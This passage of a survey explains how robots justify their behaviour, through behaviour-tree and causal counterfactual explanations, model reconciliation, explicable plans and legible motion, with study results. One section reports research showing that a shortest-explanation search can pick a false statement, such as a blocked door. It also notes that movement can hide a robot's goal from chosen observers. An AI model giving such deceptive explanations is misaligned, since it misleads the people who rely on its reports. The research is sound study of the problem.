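Ex-Plan finds a condition that blocked the foil, but doesn't rerun the agent to check whether it would have chosen the foil if that condition had been met. If both plans were possible, the choice depended on how the software picks between them, which the log may not record. The most thorough attempt to check such claims comes from work on behaviour trees.

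### Naming the parent task

A behaviour tree's structure shows which actions belong to which tasks, even if the tree contains no beliefs or desires. *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) uses this structure to answer questions while a robot works. The robot collects parts for a gearbox and inserts a large gear into a machine's chuck, a clamp that holds the gear.

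Each part of the tree, or node, reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed. The robot answers "What are you doing?" with the name of the running node. To answer "Why are you doing this?", the software searches up the tree for the nearest task with a different name, skipping nodes that only control things such as the number of retries. The result is "I look at chuck roughly in order to detect chuck." Winograd's block-moving program answered "why" questions in much the same way.

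The method can also report failures. If the robot falls back on another option, the software looks for the node that failed and produces an answer such as "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed."

These answers are quick to produce and easy to trace to the program, but they are only as good as the names the programmer chose. In a taxi simulation, the same method produced "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger."

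Climbing from an action to its parent task also cannot explain why the robot didn't do something. For example, a fallback might check whether the dishwasher door is open and open it only if it isn't. If the door is already open, the check succeeds and the robot never runs the action of opening it. Someone who asks why the robot didn't open the door needs to hear about the check, which sits beside the skipped action in the tree. They would learn only the action's purpose from its parent task.

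Han and colleagues offer a way to compare what the robot did with what a person expected. In their example, a taxi takes three extra steps to avoid a toll, and the software can display the actual and expected trees side by side and highlight the differences. This shows the person where the routes diverge, but they still have to work out that the taxi's programming treats one toll as worse than three extra steps.

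### Testing what would have changed the decision

Love and colleagues answer "why not?" questions by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the robot would have acted differently. Johnson's Debrief took a similar approach, but the newer method also calculates how each change would affect everything that depends on it.

The robot's software saves a snapshot each time it executes a node. Each snapshot records the node's result, any action it selected, and any changes in the state variables, which describe the robot and its surroundings. The software can use these snapshots to reconstruct the situation at any point.

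It also builds a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. Much of this graph comes from the tree. Every node in the tree has one variable for whether it ran and another for its result, and an action node has a third for its decision. In a sequence or fallback, a node's result affects whether the next node runs, so the graph has an arrow from the earlier node's result to the variable for whether the later node ran.

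The designer has to supply the rest as domain knowledge, including which state variables each node reads, which ones it can change, which actions it can choose, and how the state variables affect one another. The graph has separate copies of a variable for different moments, so it can show the door as closed before the robot opens it and open afterwards without a causal loop.

When someone asks "why A and not B?", the software restores the situation at the time of A and finds all the variables that could have influenced A. It then intervenes on them one at a time, setting each variable to a different value, disconnecting it from its usual causes and recalculating everything that follows with the robot's own decision-making code. If the outcome is now B, the variable's original value is a reason for A, and the changed value gives the counterfactual. If no single change leads to B, the software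 changes two variables together, then more, up to a set limit.

In the dishwasher example, even a small tree gives two answers to one question. If the check failed, the robot would open the door, so the successful check is one reason. If the door were closed, the check would fail, so the open door is also a reason.

### The memory exercise

The memory-exercise robot uses the same search to answer its caregiver. The node that chooses between ending the task and repeating the sequence reads six variables, including the user's engagement, the number of errors and the user's frustration, which is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

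The software holds the other variables constant and tries different levels of frustration. At 0.7 or lower, the node would repeat the sequence, which gives the robot both its reason and its counterfactual. The software can try only a limited number of values on a continuous scale, so 0.7 may not be the exact threshold in the robot's code.

The caregiver can ask a follow-up question, such as why frustration was 0.8 rather than 0.7. The software treats this as a new query and can search earlier snapshots for the answer. In this simulation it would probably find no earlier cause, because the researchers set each user's frustration at the start. A real person might be frustrated because the robot had already repeated the sequence three times, but the robot could give that explanation only if its causal model included the effect of repetition on frustration.

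### Did it find the right causes?

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a behaviour tree, changed one variable in the starting state and ran it again. When the robot's behaviour differed, they asked about the first difference and checked whether the explanations included the variable they had changed.

They did this 1,800 times with randomly generated trees and environments. In 1,113 cases the change made no difference to the behaviour, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the method recovered the altered variable every time within 0.4 seconds.

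The memory exercise was a harder test, with 33 nodes in the tree, 26 state variables and 177 variables in the causal graph. Love and colleagues compared a typical simulated user with four others, who were highly frustrated or lacked attention, reactivity or memory. Behaviour differed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the method again recovered the altered variable in all 196. It took 0.52 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at most, fast enough for a conversation.

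### Comparison with a language model

Language models can also answer "why not?" questions about a behaviour tree, and a designer wouldn't need to turn the question into a formal query first. Love and colleagues gave the same task to phi4, which has 14 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received descriptions of the exercise, the tree and the causal relationships, along with the full record of events and some examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason, and the other asked for several reasons with counterfactuals.

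| Method | Altered variable recovered | Explanations citing a variable that did not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Some of the invented variables were only slightly wrong, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no counterpart in the robot's software. These are more worrying because a caregiver could easily find them plausible.

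The recovery rates somewhat understate how well the language models did. The causal search could return many reasons, and it passed if the altered variable was anywhere among them. A model asked for one reason could name a different but equally valid one and fail. Love and colleagues also measured how often the models named a variable in the causal search's set. For DeepSeek-R1 with the single-reason prompt, this was 59%, higher than its 45% recovery rate but still far too low for a robot that works with patients.

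These results are weak evidence of what the best language models could do. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each had to work from one long prompt. Love and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the work into stages might help, although they expect invented reasons to remain a problem. A fairer comparison would use a strong model that could run the robot's code and test its own explanations, which is much the same as what the causal search does.

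### What "correct" means here

The perfect scores are not very surprising. The search tries every variable that could have influenced the decision, so it should find the altered one if its causal model matches the environment. The model matched in these tests because the researchers built its model of the user from the same rules as the simulation. The tests are good evidence that the software works as intended, but they can't show that its explanations would be correct for a real patient, whose behaviour nobody has written down as a set of rules.

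How much this matters depends on the reason the robot gives. When it says that it would have repeated the sequence at a frustration level of 0.7, it is describing its own decision-making code, which it has just run with that value. An explanation that it would have repeated the sequence if the user had been paying more attention also relies on the designer's assumptions about how attention affects engagement, which may be wrong. The robot's estimate of frustration may be wrong too. The explanation would still be faithful, since the estimate did cause the decision, but it would give the caregiver a false impression of the patient.

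Missing knowledge is harder to notice than wrong knowledge. If the designer forgot to record that confusion reduces engagement, the robot could still mention low engagement but would never trace it to confusion. The caregiver could not tell from the answer that a cause was missing.

The method also assumes that the same circumstances always produce the same result. Love and colleagues controlled the random variation in their simulated users to meet this condition. A real robot may grasp a cup nine times and drop it the tenth, with no difference that its sensors can detect. The method doesn't yet cover nodes that retry a task or run several tasks at once, and Han and colleagues' gearbox robot relies on retries.

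### Too many correct answers

Even when the causal model is right, the robot may find too many explanations to give. In the memory exercise, the search returned an average of 9.7 explanations per question and as many as 37. The number depended heavily on what had changed. Questions about the frustrated user produced 1.1 explanations on average, because only one node reads frustration, while questions about the user with no memory produced 18.6.

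Many of these explanations are probably part of the same causal chain. A poor memory lowers the user's accuracy, which leads to errors, which affect what the robot does next. Changing any of these could change the robot's behaviour, so the search returns each as a separate reason. Naming a foil cut Winikoff's coffee explanation from six parts to two, but every question in these tests already had a foil, so naming one doesn't solve this problem.

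The search favours explanations that change as few variables as possible, but all 37 can tie on that measure. Love and colleagues suggest further filters, such as keeping only the causes closest to the decision, the most probable alternatives or the things a person could change. These filters would often select different explanations. An engineer checking the code may want the number of errors the robot counted, while a caregiver may find it more useful to hear that a shorter sequence would have helped.

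They also suggest using a language model to summarise the full list of reasons. The model might add a reason that isn't on the list, but the software could catch that by checking each reason in the summary.

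## What must be explained when the person and the robot hold different beliefs?

A robot may have more correct reasons for its behaviour than it can usefully give. One way to choose among them is to work out which facts the listener is missing, because a sensible plan can look foolish to someone with different beliefs about the situation.

Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It can go along a corridor, across a courtyard or by lift. A nurse knows the building well but doesn't know that crates are blocking the corridor or that the lift has become slow.

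| Route | Minutes, according to the nurse | Minutes, according to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | Blocked |
| Courtyard | 7 | 7 |
| Lift | 9 | 12 |

The robot crosses the courtyard, which is the fastest route open to it. By the nurse's figures, it has wasted three minutes.

The robot could explain its reasoning by saying that it compared three routes and took the fastest. This is true, but it would probably make things worse, because the nurse would conclude that the robot can't tell seven minutes from four. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It can work for an engineer who already knows the robot's model, but most people don't know it.

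### Correcting the person's picture

Their alternative is model reconciliation, in which the robot explains a plan by correcting the differences between the two models that make the plan look wrong. The robot's model, Mᴿ, contains the current state of the world, the goal and the available actions, with their preconditions, effects and costs. The person's presumed model, Mᴴ, is the robot's estimate of how the person understands the same things. It can include mistakes about what the robot can do as well as about the building.

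Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and Best(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model Mᴿ, so C(π, Mᴿ) = Best(Mᴿ). The plan looks wrong to the person if it is not optimal in their model Mᴴ, that is, if C(π, Mᴴ) > Best(Mᴴ). In the nurse's model, the robot's plan has a cost of 7, while the best plan has a cost of 4.

An explanation E is a set of changes to Mᴴ. Each change adds or removes one statement and has to bring Mᴴ closer to Mᴿ. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the changed model M′:

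M′ = Mᴴ + E, where C(π, M′) = Best(M′)

If the robot tells the nurse "the corridor is blocked", the routes left in her model take 7 and 9 minutes. The courtyard is now the best choice, so the explanation is complete. If the robot told her only that the lift is slow, she would still think the corridor takes 4 minutes and would be as puzzled as before. The robot can therefore leave out the slow lift, even though she doesn't know about it.

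Some corrections concern the robot's body. The 2017 paper uses the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone driving it might think this is unnecessary, skip it and topple the robot. The explanation is a precondition the person didn't know about, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in.

### How much to say

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal according to that model. The robot could instead list every difference between the two models, but that list might be very long. To find the smallest set, the software tries single corrections to the person's model, then pairs, then larger sets. After each attempt, it solves the planning problem again and checks whether the robot's plan is now the best one. For the nurse, it can stop after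 one correction.

This explanation could stop satisfying the nurse if she learns more. Suppose the hospital has opened a five-minute passage through the loading bay, behind a heavy door that the robot can't open. The nurse has never heard of the passage, and she assumes the robot can open any door. "The corridor is blocked" satisfies her today, but if a colleague mentions the passage tomorrow, the trip across the courtyard will look foolish again.

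A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the person later learns about. In this case, the robot would say that the corridor is blocked and that it can't open heavy doors.

To find this explanation, the software starts from the robot's model and puts the person's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes the person could keep without any combination of them making the plan look wrong. The nurse can keep believing that the lift takes 9 minutes and that there is no passage. But if she thinks the corridor is clear, or that the robot can open heavy doors, another route may look faster, so the robot has to correct both beliefs. If a set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the software can skip every larger set that contains it.

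Both searches can be slow because *n* differences allow 2ⁿ combinations of corrections, and each combination is a new planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the time needed for a minimally complete explanation rose from 18 seconds with 3 differences to almost two hours with 10. In another, it rose only from 2 seconds to 48. The explanations for 10 differences were short, with two or three corrections needed to make the plan optimal and three to five to make the explanation monotonic.

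They also tried a faster search that replaces the full check with simpler ones, such as whether the robot's plan would work and whether the plan the person expected would now fail. This search doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. In two delivery problems, it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way. They asked 22 people to play a rescue robot and justify its routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly gave every difference between the maps. The 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. That result is unsurprising given the instruction, but it shows that people can find these explanations without an algorithm. Participants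 were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

The number of corrections is also a crude measure of an explanation's quality. Several explanations can have the same minimum number of corrections, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others even when they are formally equivalent.

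### Doing what the person expects

The robot can sometimes avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the person. Researchers call such a plan explicable. The nurse expects the robot to use the corridor, so an explicable plan would be to clear away the crates and go that way. Moving in a way that reveals the robot's goal is a related but separate problem.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that can accept a less efficient plan in exchange for a shorter explanation. In one example, a robot searches a damaged building where rubble blocks the route its commander expects. Collapsed walls have opened a shortcut, but to justify taking it the robot would have to make three corrections to the commander's map. It could instead clear rubble from another passage, which takes more work but requires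 only one correction.

The method chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − Best(Mᴿ))

provided the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. |E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's best one. The designer sets α, which determines how much that extra cost matters. At α = 0 the robot picks whichever plan needs the least explanation, however costly it is.

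Suppose the shortcut costs 6 and the route through the rubble costs 10. The shortcut scores 3 because it needs three corrections and has no extra cost. The other route scores 1 + 4α. If α is 0.25, that score is 2, so the robot clears the rubble. If α is 1, the score is 5, so the robot takes the shortcut. The two options tie at α = 0.5.

In a study with 27 people, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and needed none. Avoiding explanation altogether therefore led to much higher plan costs, although the three averages don't all come from the same maps.

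It didn't always work, either. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The game penalised wrong judgements, which encouraged caution. But the mathematics also assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model, and they often can't.

### When the robot is wrong about the listener

A larger assumption is that the robot has the person's model, Mᴴ, at all. The 2017 paper on reconciliation acknowledges that a robot would have to learn this model, but assumes that it is available in the same format as the robot's own.

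Small errors in this model can matter. Suppose a hospital porter remembers the lift taking 6 minutes. When he hears that the corridor is blocked, he will expect the robot to take the lift. Unlike the nurse, he also needs to know that the lift is slow. If the porter and the nurse are together, the robot should mention both facts. If it doesn't know what either of them remembers, it has to guess. Wang and colleagues' sets of expected actions would not help here, because they don't record the beliefs behind those expectations.

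Requiring optimal plans is also a problem. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need them, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) for hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a draining battery. A robot might do better to explain why its plan beats the one alternative the person has in mind.

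### Estimating what the person believes

A person's question often reveals their mistaken belief. Someone who asks why a robot can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks the robot has detected a cup. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. Because the robot infers the user's belief from the question, it needs no stored model of the user.

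A language model identifies the action and object in the question and compares them with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is in fact available, and whether the robot has detected the object. If the action still isn't available, the model looks for an unmet precondition. If it finds none, it tells the user that the robot hasn't been trained to perform the action.

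The user can then correct the robot. For example, the robot may say that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the software updates its record. The 2017 method, by contrast, treats the robot's model as the one the person should move towards. The change is important because robots misperceive things, and the person's belief may be more accurate.

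Besch and colleagues tested the software on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained failures to detect an object every time, and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Its suggestions for fixing a detection failure were correct 78% of the time. Some errors came from names in the robot's database, which listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes interpreted this as a bag. A glossary of unusual names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%.

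These scores average ratings by one of the researchers and by the language model that wrote the answers. The two raters agreed closely, but neither is independent, and the researchers have not yet run a user study. The method works best when the question contains the mistake. If the nurse asks why the robot crossed the courtyard, the robot cannot tell from her question how long she thinks the lift takes.

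*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer conversation, in which the person and the robot exchange missing facts until each can predict what the other will do. The person can start the exchange by interrupting, and the robot can start it when the person does something unexpected. A language model identifies who is missing which fact. If the person is missing one, the robot states it and asks them to repeat it. The paper proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot host a dinner party, but reports no results.

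Because a robot will often be unsure what someone believes, it could keep several possible models of those beliefs and assign a probability to each. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) tested this with 184 people who debated with a chat assistant about whether a venue suited a company event. Each argument raised or lowered the probability of the models that agreed with it, depending on how convincing the person found the argument. The system became better at predicting how people would rank four views of the venue, and in most rounds predicted this better than earlier methods. But it needed people to rate arguments and rank the views in every round, which a nurse won't do for a delivery robot.

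People also have beliefs about what the robot knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had 30 people teach a card-sorting rule to a virtual agent. The agent estimated what its teacher thought it had learned and spoke up when the teacher seemed to be wrong. People chose more informative cards with this agent than with two agents that didn't do this, and they rated its feedback as more useful (3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others). They didn't finish significantly sooner or feel more confident that the agent understood. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to show larger benefits.

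Even a rough estimate of the listener's beliefs can help a robot decide what to mention first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) describe a scenario in which someone asks a warehouse robot what it is doing. Many of the robot's possible plans start with a trip to the central corridor, so mentioning that step reveals little. Their method picks the steps that most increase the probability the listener assigns to the robot's actual plan, such as grabbing a red circle. They found that this conveyed the goal much faster than listing the steps in order. The method assumes that the listener already knows how the robot makes plans.

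### False corrections

An explanation counts as complete if the plan looks optimal to the person afterwards, and a false statement can achieve that as well as a true one. If a navigation fault had sent the robot across the courtyard, it could say "the corridor is blocked", and the nurse would be satisfied unless she went to look. A separate requirement rules this out, because every change to the person's model must bring it closer to the robot's.

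Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, consider what happens without that requirement. In one of their scenarios, a rescuer asks why a teammate is taking a roundabout route. The honest explanation has to mention rubble in several places. It would be shorter to say that a certain door is blocked, which is false but makes the route look sensible. Software that searches for the shortest explanation would choose the lie, without anyone having programmed it to deceive. (Language models that control robots can also produce false reports without any such search.)

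About 50 people in each of three groups judged this behaviour. One group considered a person misleading another person, one a robot misleading a person, and one a person misleading a robot. Many participants accepted the white lie, including about 60% of those who considered a robot being misled. When told that the teammate would probably find out, the groups no longer leaned towards accepting the lie, except where the teammate was a robot. These results are a poor basis for letting a hospital robot lie, since the nurses who work with it every day would soon find that doors it had reported as blocked were open. The scenario also involved an emergency and a limited radio link, which make a short lie easier to defend.

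Participants were even more accepting of a true statement that had played no part in the planning, namely that two parts of the building don't connect on the upper side of the map. Only 15% of those judging two people objected. This explanation is accurate and plausible but not faithful, and a rule against false statements wouldn't prevent it.

That rule also doesn't protect the nurse from the robot's unintentional errors. If its sensors wrongly detect crates in the corridor, the robot will replace her true belief with a false one, and she can't object because she can't see the corridor. Similarly, the wheelchair robot could replace its own true belief with a false one if its user tells it that an open drawer is closed.

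Better models of listeners would help robots choose relevant facts, but would also help them tell effective lies. Tang and colleagues plan to use theirs to generate more persuasive arguments. A sensible precaution would be to log each correction with the observation behind it, so that someone can check whether the robot had detected crates in the corridor.

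## Can a robot show its goal through movement and other signals?

All the explanations described so far use words, which take time to say. A robot's body can inform people sooner. When the hospital robot turns towards the courtyard, the nurse can tell where it is heading before it speaks and step out of its way. A robot can also look at the object it is about to pick up, point at it, flash a light, beep or project its route onto the floor.

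### The range of signals

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on how robots and virtual characters make their behaviour understandable. Twelve used text on a screen, ten used movement, six used images and five used speech, and some used more than one of these. The movements included gestures made only to communicate and ordinary actions that researchers had altered to make them more informative.

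The review found no papers on beeps or other wordless sounds, which surprised its authors. Their search terms may have missed such work. There may also be little of it, because it is hard to explain anything in beeps and speech software is widely available.

Lights have a similar problem, because people have to learn what a flashing blue lamp means. In one project praised in the review, researchers asked people online to create light patterns for a robot's internal states, then tested the patterns in a virtual study and a physical one.

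The field used terms inconsistently. Papers called much the same aim transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability or communicability, and some used one word for different things. In one paper, "accuracy" meant how well the robot performed after a lesson, while in another it meant how well people thought they could predict the robot's moves. Few of the studies compared speech with other signals, so the review offers little help to a designer choosing between speech and, for example, a light.

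### Legible and predictable movement

Of these signals, movement has the most precise theory. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often assumed went together. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

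Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write in their diaries with little effort, in their usual style, but take more care when someone else has to read their writing.

Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but at first it could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right, its goal is clear sooner, although the movement would look odd to someone who already knew which cup the robot wanted. (Predictability does for a single movement what explicability does for a whole plan.)

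The mathematics starts from the assumption that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length, and let V_G(Q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from point Q to goal G. The robot starts at S and has reached Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the path so far is proportional to the probability of that path given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with:

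P(G | path) ∝ P(path | G) × P(G)

To estimate P(path | G), Dragan and colleagues assume that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. They then take all the routes to G that begin with the observed path, as a share of all the routes from S to G. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so they use the cheapest route in each group as an approximation. The result is

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

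The top line contains the cost of reaching G along the robot's path so far, and the bottom line contains the cost of going there directly. A goal therefore becomes less likely if the path so far would be a detour to that goal.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls to zero at the end.

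### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose the cups are 20 centimetres apart and the hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. The cost is the length of the path, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), and in this example 5 centimetres counts as one unit.

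The path so far costs the same whichever cup the robot wants, and the hand started equally far from both. Those terms cancel, which leaves

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right) / 5))

where d_left and d_right are the hand's current distances from the cups in centimetres.

Halfway through the straight reach, the hand is 20.6 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 25 from the left-hand one, so the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal is 0.71. Halfway through a curved reach, the hand might be 5 centimetres further right than the right-hand cup. It is still 20.6 centimetres from that cup but now 32 from the left-hand one, so the probability rises to 0.91.

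| Share of movement completed | Weight | P(right), straight path | P(right), curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The legibility score averaged over these five moments is 0.60 for the straight path and 0.71 for the curved one. The curved path is about 13% longer (46.5 centimetres compared with 41.2). Under the same assumptions, someone who knew the goal would consider the curved path about a third as probable as the straight one.

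These figures depend on how strongly the observer reacts to detours. If 20 centimetres counted as one unit of cost, the probabilities at the halfway point would fall to 0.55 and 0.64. The arrangement of the cups matters too. If the robot were reaching for the middle of three cups, swinging to either side would suggest an outer cup, so the straight path would also be the most legible.

### Tests with people

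Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether observers interpret movement this way. The videos showed a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Each made one movement that the model scored as more predictable and another that it scored as more legible.

To test legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored 0, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. The difference between the two types of movement was statistically significant, but movement type explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. This small effect is less disappointing given that HERB's two movements also had similar legibility scores under the model,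 0.67 and 0.63.

To test predictability, other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Overall, the predictable movements scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The result held clearly for the dot but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the human, but the p-value they print for that comparison is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

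To find out why, they asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach. Each described a different path. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model was based on the assumption that everyone expected the same efficient path, but people had different ideas about what was efficient, or even possible, for a robot like this.

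### Too much exaggeration

In the two-goal case that Dragan and Srinivasa analysed, the software could keep raising the legibility score by pushing the path further from the wrong goal. A person watching such a movement might conclude that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit, β, on the cost of the path, and tested seven versions of the dot's movement with 297 people.

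Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers expected a drop at the highest setting, 320, but found no significant one. Most people who saw the 320 version either answered almost immediately or waited until the end, so the score gave little information about the middle of the movement.

In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. With a limit of 40, they were more confident and more often correct than with the straight path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal. A moderate curve helps people infer the goal, but a very wide one can make them doubt that they understand the robot.

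Watching a video is also easier than working next to a robot. In Dragan's later research, people had to act on what they thought the robot's goal was. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), legible movement made the interaction more fluent and increased people's sense of collaboration. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that both legible and predictable movement improved task performance and people's trust and comfort.

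### What a person in a hallway needs to know

When a robot and a person move towards each other, the robot's destination may be obvious, but the person still needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied this situation with 45 people in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each person walked back and forth, placing stickers at both ends, while a robot came the other way. Each did this with five versions of the robot's navigation software.

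For each encounter, the researchers estimated how long before the closest point the two were already on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance. They also asked people to rate the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

| What the robot's movement emphasised | Seconds before closest point | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was emerging between them | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| A passing side chosen to suit the person | 1.16 | 5.66 |
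| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Emphasising the robot's destination was no better than emphasising nothing. Going straight down the middle of the hallway showed most clearly that the robot was heading for the end. This was also the most efficient route, and the person had to guess how to get past.

Some of the benefit may have come from the robot moving out of the way. In the three versions that emphasised a side, the robot also did more to avoid a collision, and in a hallway a robot can't show that it will pass on the left without clearing some space on the right. People's own reports don't resolve this, because they gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go. The researchers also added the timing analysis after the experiment.

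Shared conventions had some influence, since people and robots passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, but they did not prevent late adjustments. The robot that chose a side at random followed the convention only 51% of the time, yet it resolved conflicts earlier than the two versions that did not show which side they would take.

Goyal and colleagues then repeated three of the conditions with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. These people rated the three robots about equally, but conflicts still resolved earlier with the two robots that showed a passing side (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point) than with the robot that emphasised nothing (0.81 seconds). People may therefore respond to a robot's movement without paying enough attention to form an opinion of it.

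### Learned movements, clutter and several observers

Early methods calculated a legible path from a formula, while more recent ones teach a neural network to produce one. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by gradually refining random noise, on 200 demonstrations per task. They then added small networks trained on the most legible and the most efficient demonstrations. If another possible goal lies within an ellipse around the robot's route, the software uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one.

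The new method avoids exaggerated movement when the goal is already obvious. Efficiency scores in simulated navigation ran from about 0 to 1, based on the range of the training demonstrations. When two goals were close together, the ordinary policy scored 0.77, the new method scored 0.47, and an earlier method called Legibility Diffuser scored 0.02. When the goals were far apart, the new method scored 0.85 and the ordinary policy scored 0.61.

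The study used distance from the wrong goal as a substitute for legibility, and Legibility Diffuser stayed further away. That distance doesn't show whether a person would understand the movement, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have yet to run a user study. Their software also took about five seconds to generate a movement, as did the ordinary policy. In a shared task, that wait could easily be longer than the time a person would save by recognising the goal early.

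Many tests use scenes much simpler than a real kitchen counter. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that one learned system was evaluated with a calculated score and two evenly spaced objects on an uncluttered surface. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the software made a reach more legible by moving the hand closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, which could look clumsy.

A robot may also have several observers who each see only part of its route. A nurse who can see only the last few metres before a doorway learns nothing from a curve the robot makes further back. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate score for each observer from the part of the path they can see, then search for a path that scores well across all of them. The same method can hide the goal from chosen observers by making a decoy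 goal look more likely.

### Goals without reasons

Besides showing a robot's own goal, movement can sometimes show what the robot has inferred about a person's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for people with motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick while the software infers what they want and helps. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, a direct path doesn't show which one the software has inferred the user wants. The user may then keep steering unnecessarily or notice a mistake too late.

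Their software favours movements that would be much more likely if the user wanted the inferred object than if they wanted the object most easily confused with it. When the user sees that the arm has inferred the right object, they can let go of the joystick and the arm will finish the reach. The robot takes more control only when it is confident and close to the object. In studies with 20 people using a simulation and 15 using a physical arm, this approach helped users understand what the robot had inferred and reduced the effort of controlling it.

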